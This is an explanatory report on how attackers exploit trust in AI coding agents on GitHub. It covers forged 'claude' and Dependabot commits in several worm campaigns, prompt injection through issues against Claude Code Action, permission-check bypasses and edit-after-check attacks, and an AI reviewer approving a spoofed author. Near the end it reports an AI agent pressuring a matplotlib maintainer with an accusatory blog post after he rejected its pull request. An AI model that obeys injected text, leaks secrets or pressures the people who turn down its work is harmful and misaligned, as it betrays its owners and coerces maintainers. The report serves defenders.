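# How attackers abuse trust in AI agents, and what happens when agents deploy code without human review

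## How code reaches production, and where AI agents are trusted along the way

Software companies keep their code in repositories, shared stores that hold the current files and a history of every change. A programmer's change passes several points where a person or program can inspect it and stop it before it reaches production, the live systems and data that customers use. Coding agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools, now work at most of these points. They can read and change files, run commands and submit code by themselves. Organisations give these agents accounts and credentials, and some let them skip checks that a human colleague would have to pass. A person or program has trusted status when an organisation grants it such access or exemptions because of who or what the organisation believes it to be. Attackers have exploited agents' trusted status, and agents have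 also caused damage with no attacker involved.

Companies that build AI models report that AI writes most of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell coding models. The share appears lower elsewhere. A study published in *Science* in January found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined on GitHub in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Pichai also said that engineers approve all of Google's code, according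 to Keegan of Sherwood News. The amount of code to approve is growing. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

### From commit to production

Suppose a developer fixes how an online shop's invoice page rounds sales tax. The shop keeps its repository on GitHub, a code hosting service.

The developer edits a file on a laptop and records the edit as a commit: a snapshot of the files with a message, a date, and a name and email for the author. Nobody needs permission for this, since Git, the program that makes commits, runs locally. Permission first comes in when the developer pushes the commit to GitHub, because the server then demands a credential with write access to the repository. Often that credential is an access token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act with a given account's permissions.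 "Tokens are essentially passwords", as GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* puts it. They differ a good deal in how long they last and whom they stand for, as GitHub's reference list of credentials shows:

| Credential | Acts for | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token, classic | A user | Long-lived; lapses after a year without use |
| Personal access token, fine-grained | A user | Up to one year, or no expiry |
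| SSH key | A user | Long-lived; lapses after a year without use |
| Deploy key | A repository | No expiry date |
| App installation token | An installed app, such as a bot | One hour |
| The build pipeline's own token | One run of the pipeline | Until the job ends |

An app installation token expires after an hour, which limits how long a thief can use it. A deploy key keeps working even after the person who created it has left, and one with write access to an organisation's repository can do what an administrator can. A coding agent that a developer starts in a terminal commonly uses whatever credentials are already on the machine, in which case GitHub cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

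Next the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that others can inspect before it is merged, which means accepted into a shared branch of the code. A reviewer compares the old files with the new ones. For the tax fix, the reviewer checks that the rounding is right and that the change includes nothing unrelated, such as a new outside package or an edit to the login code.

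Branch rules can make this inspection mandatory. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a set number of approvals from people with write access, or approval from a "code owner", the person or team responsible for the files concerned. They can also have GitHub cancel an approval if the content later changes, and require approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who pushed it. These last two settings guard against someone getting approval for a harmless change and then adding to it.

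The rules have gaps, some of which matter more once programs take part. By default, the rules do not apply to administrators. Many teams also require status checks, which are automated tests whose results decide whether a merge can go ahead. Any person or integration with write access can set the state of a check unless administrators have named one app as its only accepted source. A skipped check also satisfies the rule. Where no rule requires a review, teams sometimes merge agents' pull requests with no recorded inspection by a person other than the author (an unreviewed merge). Once the tax fix meets the conditions, anyone with write access can merge it, or GitHub can do so automatically.

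The merge starts the build pipeline, the automation (often called CI/CD) that tests, packages and deploys code after a change. A workflow file in the repository specifies what the pipeline runs, when, and with which permissions. No person logs in for this step. Instead, GitHub issues each job a new token that is valid only for that repository and, on GitHub's own machines, for at most six hours. The pipeline may also hold longer-lived secrets, such as the password to a cloud account or the key for publishing a package.

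The workflow file is in the same repository as the code, so a pull request can change the file and therefore what the pipeline does with those secrets. GitHub tells reviewers of its own agent's work to watch especially for such edits. Many pipelines also start at the pull request, so that tests run before anyone reviews the code. Unapproved code then runs on the organisation's account, and the workflow file largely determines which secrets that code can access.

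The last check comes just before production. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how an administrator can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers for a deployment. Until one of them approves, the job cannot proceed or read the environment's secrets. Another setting prevents whoever started the deployment from approving it. Here too, the defaults are loose. Administrators can bypass the check, and the option to allow deployments only from protected branches allows every branch if the repository protects none. On the cheaper plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories. If the shop uses this check and a reviewer approves the deployment, customers see the corrected tax.

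### Author field, account and signature

GitHub displays each commit with a name, often next to a photograph and a link to a profile. The name comes from the commit's author field, which contains a name and email that whoever makes the commit can set to anything. GitHub looks for a registered account with that email and shows its profile, so a stranger who enters a colleague's address gets the colleague's profile. Most readers take what GitHub displays as a record of who made the change.

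ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* dissects one such forgery, dated 9 January 2026 (the date, too, is whatever the committer enters). It bore the name of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, and it appeared under the web address of actions/checkout, a component that a great many build pipelines use. Rauch had not written it and nobody had merged it. GitHub stores a project and its copies together, which means that anyone can open a commit from a copy through the original project's address.

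The authenticated account is the one whose credential the server accepted when the commit was pushed. GitHub checks this credential and rejects the push without it. The account can differ from the author field for innocent reasons, such as when a maintainer applies a patch that someone else wrote. It shows only that whoever pushed the commit had a working credential. The account looks the same whether its owner typed the command, a thief used a stolen token, or an agent ran in the owner's terminal.

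A cryptographic signature ties the content of a commit to a private key. GitHub checks the signature against the public key registered to an account and marks the commit "Verified" if they match. This shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this content, but not that the change is safe or that anyone read it. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes two further limits. If the author and the committer are different people, the signature covers only the committer, and GitHub flags the difference only if the author has turned on an optional setting called vigilant mode. A verified commit also stays verified after the owner revokes the key, even if they revoked it because it was stolen.

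Few developers sign their commits. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues measured 50,328 critical open-source projects on GitHub and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and 72.1% of projects contained no signed commits. They judged that attackers could abuse the contribution workflow in 85.9% of the projects. Outside vigilant mode, GitHub shows no warning on an unsigned commit, only the absence of a badge. Nearly all honest commits lack the badge too, so a reviewer learns little from its absence. Administrators can close this gap by requiring signatures on a branch, but every contributor must then set up a key.

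Bots are a partial exception because GitHub enabled signing for all of them by default, as its product director Hutchings announced. This works only when the bot authenticates as itself and doesn't change the author details. An unsigned commit under a bot's name is therefore worth checking, though some genuine bot commits are also unsigned. Attackers have still pushed malicious commits under bots' names.

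### What a coding agent adds

An ordinary build script holds credentials and runs unattended, but its steps are fixed. A coding agent decides its next step from the text it reads, much of which outsiders write. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) lists README files, issue descriptions, code comments, package metadata, web pages and the output of other tools as sources of this text. Many agents also read an instruction file, which is a text file of project guidance such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

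The same survey sorts the use of agents into six levels, from autocompletion (L0) to agents that start tasks on their own (L5). The steps to L3 and L4 matter most for security. At L3 the agent begins to run commands, while a person supervises and approves the risky ones. At L4 the person sees only the finished result, such as a pull request, and by then a mistake may already have reached shared systems. One product can operate at either level, depending on its settings.

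Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant hiding a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening model to approve the application. The post compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent mechanism. It receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, so developers can make prompt injection less likely to work but, according to the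 post, may never be able to rule it out.

Prompt injection is especially hard to detect in code repositories. Detection tools have to distinguish instructions from data, and Jha and colleagues point out that legitimate documentation is full of instructions, such as how to install the software.

Injection does harm because the agent has powers that whoever wrote the injected text lacks. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the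 compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there.

Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler drawing authority from both the company and the user, with no way to keep the two apart. He proposed making every request carry its own permission, so that a user with no right to the billing file could not pass that right to the compiler. David C argues that this kind of fix is not possible for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", and that designers should limit what a confused model can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading bug reports from the public would then have only the public's privileges. This would make such agents much less convenient, since people deploy them to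 do things the public cannot.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that together let anyone who can get text in front of an agent use it to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The theft needs all three. His example was a connector that let agents work with GitHub. An agent using it could read public issues (which anyone can file), access private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private data. Vendors have mostly fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. Willison is scornful of filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the request until one version works.

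His test concerns stolen data, but a coding agent can do other kinds of harm. If the agent can change code or delete files, that permission plus untrusted text is enough for an attacker to do damage, even if the agent can't send data out.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which takes on a task and returns a pull request, is one example of how a vendor can restrict these powers. GitHub says the agent never receives comments from users without write access, can push to only one branch, and cannot approve or merge pull requests. The person who requested the work cannot approve it either. A firewall restricts the agent's internet access, and a person must approve pipeline runs on its changes. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* adds that the agent gets none of the organisation's pipeline secrets unless someone places them in the agent's own environment. These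 are the vendor's claims about its own product, and customers can switch off both the firewall and the approval requirement for pipeline runs. Elsewhere, defaults have moved towards less supervision. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which lets its agent Claude Code proceed without asking the user about each step, the default on three of its plans.

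### Four kinds of abuse, and plain error

An attacker can impersonate an agent without involving it, for instance by writing the agent's name in the author field of a change. The attacker hopes that a reviewer or an automated rule will trust the name and approve the change. Checking the authenticated account or the signature exposes the fraud.

Hijacking an agent defeats those checks, because the agent, its account and its signature are all real. The attacker supplies text, usually a prompt injection, and the agent acts on it with its own credentials. The damage depends on what those credentials allow.

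In tampering, the attacker alters the tool before the victim runs it, through a poisoned release, an extension or an instruction file. This is often a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust and install. A single alteration can spread to every project that takes the update.

An attacker can also exploit people's trust in an agent's output without tampering with the agent. Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, so an attacker can publish malware under one of those names and wait for someone to install it. An agent may also write a security flaw that a person merges and an attacker later finds. Jha and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a control group but believed it was more secure. Another study, of programming in C, found a smaller effect.

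An agent can also make a harmful mistake with no attacker present. Jha and colleagues class this agent with the manipulated one, calling both compromised agents. That grouping makes sense for limiting damage, since an agent cannot use a permission it does not have, whatever caused the error. It is less useful for prevention, because checks designed to catch an attacker can miss an agent's own mistake. Suppose an agent is assigned to clear out test records and has a token that also opens the production database. If it picks the wrong database, there is no forged name to detect and no hostile text to filter, and every credential is valid. Least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task needs, does address this case. With a token for the test database alone, the same mistake would have been harmless.

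## Malicious commits under the names of bots and AI assistants

Attackers were impersonating bots well before coding agents became common. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, monitors the outside packages a project uses and opens a pull request when one of them has a new version. A busy project gets many of these pull requests, nearly all of them routine. Between 8 and 11 July 2023, someone pushed commits to hundreds of public and private repositories, with "dependabot[bot]" shown as the author and "fix" as the entire message. Checkmarx's *Surprise* (2023) describes two recurring changes. The commits added a workflow file that sent the repository's secrets to the attackers every time someone pushed code. They also added a line to the end of every JavaScript file to copy passwords as visitors typed them into web forms.

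The attackers made the commits with personal access tokens stolen from the owners, without involving the real Dependabot. These tokens need no second login step. Checkmarx established the theft by contacting victims, one of whom went through his access logs with the researchers that September. Nobody found out how the tokens had leaked, though the researchers suspected a malicious package on the victims' machines. At the time, GitHub showed token activity only to enterprise customers, so most victims could not use it to check the displayed author.

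Accounts differ on whether the commits deceived any maintainers. *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, says that maintainers merged the commits, which would mean someone had a chance to inspect them first. Checkmarx doesn't report that maintainers merged them, and the catalogue entry also says that the attackers used the stolen tokens to push directly, which adds commits to a branch without a merge.

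### Automatic merging for bots

Some teams let a workflow merge Dependabot's pull requests without anyone reading them. The obvious way for the workflow to confirm that a pull request is Dependabot's is to check whether the "actor" is "dependabot[bot]". A forged author field does not pass this check, because GitHub takes the actor from the authenticated account. But the actor is the account that caused the latest event, which may not be the account that opened the pull request.

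Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, showed how an outsider can use Dependabot to get malicious code merged. The attacker copies the target project, adds a malicious change and turns on Dependabot in the copy. Dependabot creates an update branch that includes the malicious change, and the attacker opens a pull request from that branch to the original project. The merge workflow starts but stops because the actor is the attacker. As owner of the copy, the attacker can then have Dependabot refresh the branch. This also updates the pull request, so the workflow starts again. This time the actor is Dependabot, and the workflow merges everything on the branch.

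Dependabot is the confused deputy here. It does what it should at each step, yet its name ends up vouching for a stranger's code.

Vincent found the flaw in Spring Security, a widely used Java framework, and in tRPC, a programming library whose workflow trusted the update bot Renovate as well as Dependabot. He tested the attack on his own clone of Spring Security, and both projects have since fixed their workflows. The package manager Homebrew's check was safer because it was based on who had opened the pull request, and Vincent knew of no way to make Dependabot open one in somebody else's repository. He also listed five places where a workflow can look up a user's identity, two of which contain only the commit author's name, which can be forged.

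According to BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot*, attackers used Vincent's technique in December 2024 against the Kong Ingress Controller, which routes traffic into clusters of servers. In January 2026 GitHub removed several of Dependabot's comment commands, including the one to merge but not the one that refreshes a branch. BoostSecurity, which makes a scanner for such flaws, says it still finds vulnerable workflows in important open-source projects, and that other bots can be exploited in the same way if the public can trigger them.

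### Megalodon: invented bots and stolen keys

On 18 May 2026, an automated campaign called Megalodon pushed 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories in a little over six hours, according to the security company SafeDep, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The commits used four invented author names (build-bot, auto-ci, ci-bot and pipeline-bot) and seven messages that imitated routine maintenance of the build pipeline. Each commit added a workflow file that collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and access tokens from the build machine. One version of the workflow ran on every push and pull request. The other ran only when started manually, which the attacker could do later with a stolen token.

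The bot names disguised the commits but gave the attacker no access. SafeDep says the attacker pushed with stolen personal access tokens or deploy keys. It also mentions throwaway GitHub accounts with random eight-character names, but a new account cannot write to a stranger's repository, so the attacker must have used the stolen credentials to push.

Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about infected computers, tried to trace the credentials. It compared 978 usernames linked to the affected repositories with its database of machines infected by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and tokens, and found 331 matches, about a third. From these and some further matches by email address, the company concluded that the credentials for every account had come from infostealer data. That conclusion goes well beyond what a one-third match supports. A match also shows only that a user's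 computer was infected at some point, and the GitHub token could have leaked some other way.

StepSecurity (2026), which sells build-pipeline security, reports that the attacker pushed the commits straight to the default branch of repositories with weak branch protection, without a pull request and so without review. The Hacker News writes that the malware runs once an owner "merges the commit", which does not fit a direct push. With a direct push, the forged names could have misled only someone who read the commit history later.

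We know of one maintainer who missed such a commit. The attack affected nine repositories of Tiledesk, an open-source live-chat platform, and StepSecurity found the planted workflow in versions 2.18.6 to 2.18.12 of the platform's server package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The attacker never touched Tiledesk's npm account. According to SafeDep in SecurityWeek (2026), the maintainer published from the poisoned source "without realizing it". The workflow runs only in a build pipeline, so it does nothing when a customer installs the package. The commit was under the name build-bot, but SafeDep does not report whether the maintainer saw that name and moved on or never opened the commit history.

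### Worms that commit as Claude

Megalodon's bot names were generic, but other attackers in 2026 used the name of a real AI assistant. They did this through worms, which use credentials stolen from one victim to spread to the next.

On 30 April, a wave of the worm family Mini Shai-Hulud spread through intercom-client, the official npm package for connecting to the customer-service company Intercom. Upwind (2026), a security vendor, analyzed the code and found that the worm disguised its commits with the name "claude" and the message "chore: update dependencies". The commits added files to the settings folders for Claude Code and the editor VS Code. These files start the worm when a developer opens the project in VS Code or begins a Claude Code session. The worm could plant them on up to 50 branches of a repository.

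The other name it used was Dependabot's, under which it committed a workflow file disguised as a code formatter. The workflow wrote the repository's secrets to a file for the attacker to download. The commit went on a new branch whose name began with "dependabout", a misspelling that Upwind interprets as a way to avoid rules that apply to Dependabot's real branches. The workflow ran as soon as the branch was created, so the attacker could collect the secrets without anyone merging it.

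IronWorm appeared a month later. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) traces it to npm packages published from one account, asteroiddao. Installing any of them ran a hidden program that searched the machine for credentials, including keys for AI services and the login files of coding agents. The worm stole the credentials of a developer with the account name ocrybit and used them to push malware into repositories the account could reach. JFrog counted 57 such commits across nine organisations. The true number may be much higher, because the account also made around 4,500 contributions to private projects that month.

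These commits listed "claude" as the author, with an address at GitHub's no-reply domain. A typical message was "fix: resolve lint warnings", the kind of cleanup people give to an assistant. IronWorm also gave each commit the date of the project's last genuine one. In one old repository, this made Claude appear to be the author of a change from about thirteen years earlier, long before Claude existed. GitHub's pipeline history showed the real dates, all within the previous few days, and the real account, ocrybit.

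IronWorm's code contains a second routine that JFrog never saw in use. It replaces one of a project's workflow files with one that collects secrets, and commits the change under the name of Dependabot, Renovate or GitHub's own automation. JFrog thinks the names were chosen deliberately, because it looks natural for an AI assistant to edit a package's build settings and for a bot to edit a workflow. Mini Shai-Hulud divided its two names in much the same way.

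A third worm, easily confused with IronWorm, used Claude's name in August. *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (Aguirre, 2026) describes this worm, which began on 4 August with keyv, a small storage library that a great many projects include without their developers having chosen it. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) calls the worm CHAINDROP, and the security company Wiz classes it as a descendant of Mini Shai-Hulud. Counts of the damage vary widely. According to The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026), SafeDep verified 353 poisoned versions of 79 packages, while Aikido reported 1,381 versions of at least 868 packages. Aguirre also gives 1,381 versions, but of only 434 packages.

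The signature in Aguirre's title is GitHub's own. The worm creates its commits through an interface on GitHub's servers, and GitHub signs commits made this way, so by Aguirre's account they show the green "Verified" badge beside Claude's name. The badge would prove only that GitHub received a request with a working token. Aguirre, whose employer Safety sells a filter for malicious packages, inferred this from text strings inside the malware, and he cautions that such strings show what a program can do, not what it did. Upwind found that the April wave called the same interface, so if Aguirre's inference is right, GitHub signed those commits too.

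Both of these worms treat the branches of Dependabot and GitHub's Copilot agent as a special case. Aguirre found the branch patterns in the code but could not tell whether the worm sought those branches or avoided them. Aikido's analysis established that it skips them. Aguirre's explanation is that bots' branches are disposable, while the attacker wants branches that people will merge. Dependabot does overwrite its own branches, as Vincent's attack shows, so a file planted there might not last. The claim about what the attacker wants is a guess, though a reasonable one.

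The August outbreak began in keyv, where the attacker did not need anybody's approval. Cycode's *No install required* (2026) reports that the attacker, who had hijacked the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer, Jared Wray, pushed a malicious commit directly to the main branch at 09:02 UTC. The files that launch the worm from VS Code or Claude Code followed two minutes later, and the poisoned release reached npm at 09:35. The release carried a valid provenance attestation, a signed record of how and from what source a package was built, because the project's real pipeline had built it from source code that the attacker had changed.

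### Did the names help?

In all of these campaigns a stolen credential had already decided whether the code got in:

| Campaign | Name on the commits | Source of write access | Where the commits went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Dependabot, July 2023 | dependabot[bot] | Personal access tokens | Existing repositories, by direct push |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, April 2026 | claude, dependabot[bot] | Tokens from infected machines | Up to 50 branches, plus one new branch |
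| Megalodon, May 2026 | Four invented bots | Personal access tokens or deploy keys | Default branch |
| IronWorm, June 2026 | claude | One developer's credentials | Repositories that developer could write to |
| keyv worm, August 2026 | claude | A maintainer's account, then stolen tokens | Main branch of keyv, then up to 50 branches per repository |

So the names could matter only afterwards, by keeping anyone who came across a commit from looking into it. The analysts are fairly sure that the names had this effect, or would. Upwind writes that a commit from "claude" would "very plausibly pass code review without scrutiny". getcommit.dev's *IronWorm Commits as “claude.” It Steals Your Anthropic and OpenAI Keys* (2026) says that a reviewer "might assume" the assistant was doing its job. ITPro's *Hackers are spoofing themselves as GitHub's Dependabot to steal user passwords* reports that researchers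 in 2023 thought Dependabot's name and a blank avatar were probably enough to convince most users. Aguirre believes that developers stopped reading agents' commits closely months ago.

None of these analysts identifies a developer who approved or ignored a malicious commit because of the name on it, though they may well be right about people's habits. Nearly all of this analysis also comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. A maintainer's testimony or an approval in a repository's log would be better evidence. So would a comparison of how long malicious commits survive under a bot's name and under the real account owner's name, but no one has published one for these campaigns. Tiledesk is the closest to a confirmed case, and the name there belonged to an invented build bot, not an AI assistant. Researchers have shown that a forged name can deceive an AI reviewer, but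 that is weak evidence about human reviewers.

Attackers' continued use of Claude's name is weak evidence that it helps them, because they copy one another. Every use of "claude" since the spring could stem from one author's hunch. JFrog notes that IronWorm uses the same commit names as Shai-Hulud, and the August worm descends from the April one. Hudson Rock adds that TeamPCP, the criminal group behind Mini Shai-Hulud, leaked its own source code and so invited imitators.

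The name also made the commits easier to find, because malicious commits under the account owner's own name would have been harder to distinguish from legitimate work. JFrog extracted the commit author's address and the commit message from IronWorm's code, searched GitHub for them, and immediately found fourteen matches. StepSecurity published the identities forged by Megalodon so that others could run similar searches.

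Cycode suggests that the false author name causes harm during the investigation. A response team that sorts commits by author will start by examining an AI agent, while the thief can still use the stolen human account. Cycode gives no example of a team making this mistake. JFrog's researchers did start with commits by "claude", but they found the stolen account when they opened the pipeline history.

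## AI reviewers that trusted the wrong identity

In the campaigns described so far, a forged name could at most mislead a person who read the commit later. It can do more when a team acts on an AI model's reviews of pull requests. Manifold Security demonstrated this in April 2026 with a review workflow built on Anthropic's Claude.

### An approval rule for famous developers

The workflow had instructions to automatically approve any request from "recognized industry legends", according to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, which summarises a report in The Register. The researchers prepared a malicious change and set the commit's author name and email to those of a trusted developer. Claude approved it without independently checking the code. The blog post *co authored by is a lie* adds that the forgery took two Git commands and no stolen credentials, and that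 the change was then merged. The post's author promotes a tool for recording where code comes from.

The two accounts differ on where the phrase about legends came from. The blog post presents it as Claude's description of the forged author. SC Media says it was in the workflow's configuration. If so, Claude was following a bad instruction and did not decide by itself that fame was a reason to approve.

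The result depends heavily on that configuration. Someone had to make an author's fame a reason to approve code, let Claude rely on the author field instead of the account that opened the pull request, and let Claude's approval lead to a merge. Changing any one of these would probably have stopped the attack. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence of how Claude treats a famous name when it is told only to review the code.

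SC Media does not report the number of trials or mention a run in which the same change came from an unknown name. Such a run would have shown whether Claude skipped the code because of the name or read it and missed the problem. Manifold's claim that AI models can be "consistently fooled" in this way needs that kind of evidence. The company also contrasts the models with human reviewers, who it suggests might question an unusual change. The analysts who studied the worms that committed as "claude" expected the opposite of human reviewers, but neither group had measurements.

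A simple script with an approval rule would have needed a list of trusted people, which could have used account names that GitHub authenticates. A rule that refers to "industry legends" instead requires Claude to work out who qualifies from what it learned in training. Claude sees the name only as text in its input, so it can't tell whether GitHub verified the name or a stranger typed it unless the workflow supplies that information separately.

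### A permission check that any GitHub App could pass

Manifold set up the weak rule for its own test, but *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code Action, a product that Anthropic distributes. RyotaK works for GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security testing company. Claude Code Action runs Claude Code inside a project's build pipeline on GitHub, where it can review code, sort incoming issues and write changes on request. By default it can read and write the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

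Because a stranger's issue can contain a prompt injection, Anthropic had the action check who had triggered it, and only users with write access to the repository were supposed to pass. These users can already change the code, so they would gain little by tricking Claude into doing it.

The check made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are programs registered with GitHub that act under their own bot accounts. It let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]" without looking up the account's permissions. RyotaK says this seems reasonable at first, because a repository's administrators normally choose which apps to install.

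But any GitHub user can register an app and install it on their own repository. The app can then open issues and pull requests in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it, just as an ordinary user can. An attacker's app could file an issue in the target project and pass the check without any permissions there. GitHub had authenticated the app correctly, but the check wrongly assumed that the project's administrators had chosen it because it was an app.

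Only one of Claude Code Action's two modes was open to this attack. When someone calls Claude by writing "@claude" in a comment, a second check confirms that the account belongs to a person. The vulnerable mode, which runs a prompt the project wrote in advance for jobs such as sorting new issues, lacked that check.

Anthropic used this second mode to sort issues in its own Claude Code repository. RyotaK found that text in an issue could lead Claude to read the secrets available to its own process and write them into the issue, where the attacker could collect them. The most valuable were the credentials that the workflow uses to prove its identity to Anthropic's server, which issues an access token for Claude's GitHub App in exchange. An attacker whose own app had no permissions could use the stolen credentials to get such a token, and with it write access to the repository, including its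 workflow files.

The repository for Claude Code Action itself had a similar workflow. An attacker who took over the repository could have put malicious code into the action, and other projects would then have run that code in their own pipelines. Projects that had pinned the action to an earlier commit would have kept running the old code, so RyotaK's claim that every repository using the action would have been compromised is slightly too broad.

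RyotaK tested all of this in his own repositories, not Anthropic's. He gives no success rate for the injection and notes that the short example in his article would not work reliably without more careful wording.

RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by adding the missing check for a human account. Related problems took several more rounds of fixes between February and April, so the four-day patch reported in The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* covers only the bypass. RyotaK lists version 1.0.94 as containing the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid him $4,800 in total.

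### Text that changed after the check

Some workflows skipped the permission check entirely by using a setting that lets anyone trigger the action. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and advised using it only with "extremely limited permissions", such as those needed to label issues. Anthropic's own issue-sorting workflow used the setting, and so did the official example that other projects copied. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes another coding agent.

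RyotaK argued that permission to label issues is not very limited, because on GitHub it also lets the holder edit other people's issues. He described an attack that uses this permission to get past a working check elsewhere in the same project. The attacker first gets the issue-sorting workflow to publish its token, then waits for a trusted developer to open an issue that calls on Claude, and edits the issue before Claude reads it. The check passes because the developer did open the issue, and Claude treats the attacker's text as the developer's request.

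The security researcher John Stawinski had reported a weakness of this kind in February 2026, in which someone could change the text after a trusted person had started the review. The check covers only the person, and Claude reads the text after the check. If the text changes in between, Claude works from something the trusted person may never have seen.

Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. Like GitHub's option to cancel an approval when the code changes, this ties a person's trust to one version of the text. The change does not help if the text was malicious from the start. If a developer calls on Claude under a stranger's issue, the developer passes every identity check, and Claude then reads what the stranger wrote.

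Researchers have continued to find flaws in the action. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged found a series of ways to extract secrets from the workflow Anthropic runs on its Claude Code repository. Meged is an engineer at Novee Security, which builds AI agents for security testing. Anthropic paid him for each finding and fixed it, and he used each fix to work out where to look next. He says the last method made no connection to an outside server and left nothing in the logs.

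Meged blames the harness, the software around the model that turns its output into commands and controls which commands can run. In his account, one part of the harness approves a command because it looks safe, and another publishes the output by default. Each step is defensible alone, but together they leak a secret. RyotaK's evidence supports this view. He says he has reported around 50 flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Both men work for companies that sell testing, but Anthropic accepted many of their findings, as its fixes and payments show.

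### Who sent a change and what it does

Manifold's workflow and Anthropic's check both relied on identity, but for different purposes. Anthropic's check used it to decide whether someone was entitled to use Claude's permissions. That decision has to depend on identity, but the action got it wrong because it accepted the wrong evidence. Manifold's workflow used identity to decide whether code was safe to merge. Even correctly identifying the author would not have shown that the code was safe, since trusted developers make mistakes and attackers can steal their accounts.

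The author field can also mislead when nobody has forged it. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes a 338-line contribution that Claude Code wrote. Git recorded kody-w as the author because the agent used the name and email already set on his computer. He disclosed Claude's part in the pull request description, but GitHub's contributor list lists only him. A rule that exempts kody-w from review would also exempt whatever his agent writes, whether or not he has read it.

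A reviewer also can't rely on the rest of a commit's description, and has to look at the files to find out what a change does. The fake commit in Guillermo Rauch's name had a message that imitated a legitimate bug fix and cited a pull request, but that reference was also fake, according to ramimac.me.

AI reviewers can recognise malicious code, at least when the malice is obvious. Digitpatrox carries a report on an earlier campaign in which someone sent malicious pull requests to several open-source projects, with at least 18 identical copies. Bogdan Stanga, a Google engineer, recreated the pull request and submitted it to Presubmit's AI Reviewer, which immediately flagged a critical security problem. This was one test with a different tool and different code, so it can't be compared directly with Manifold's, but it makes it less likely that Manifold's result came about because AI models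 generally can't recognise malicious code.

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, uses a system based on language models to examine what each relevant code change adds or removes and classify it as harmless or malicious. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the company's repositories receive nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from inside and outside the company. sysdesign-wiki's summary of their post (2026) describes two attacks on these repositories. In one, the attacker hid a command in a file name so that a workflow would run it. In the other, the attacker put prompt injections in issues to target a sorting workflow built on Claude Code Action.

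Datadog caught both attacks, but the first had already run code, and the company relied on other defences to limit the damage. If a pipeline runs code before approval, even a fast and accurate reviewer can be too late. An AI reviewer that inspects the whole change avoids the problem of forged names, but it also reads any instructions the attacker has put there, which exposes it to prompt injection.

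### Shortcuts for known contributors

Maintainers still have good reasons to consider who sent a change. Many open-source maintainers have more pull requests than they can read carefully. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, spf13 writes that his repositories have changes waiting from people who took the trouble to understand the code, write tests and submit clean work. Someone with years of useful contributions is less likely to send malware than an account created yesterday. A maintainer with one free hour can reasonably spend more of it on the new account's code, or take the experienced contributor's work first.

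An AI agent has argued for the opposite principle. In February 2026 it opened a pull request for matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, that offered a small performance improvement. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed it. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, and told him, "Judge the code, not the coder." This is a sound rule for deciding whether code is safe. But it would require maintainers to read everything anyone sends, and an agent can produce pull requests much faster than a volunteer can read them.

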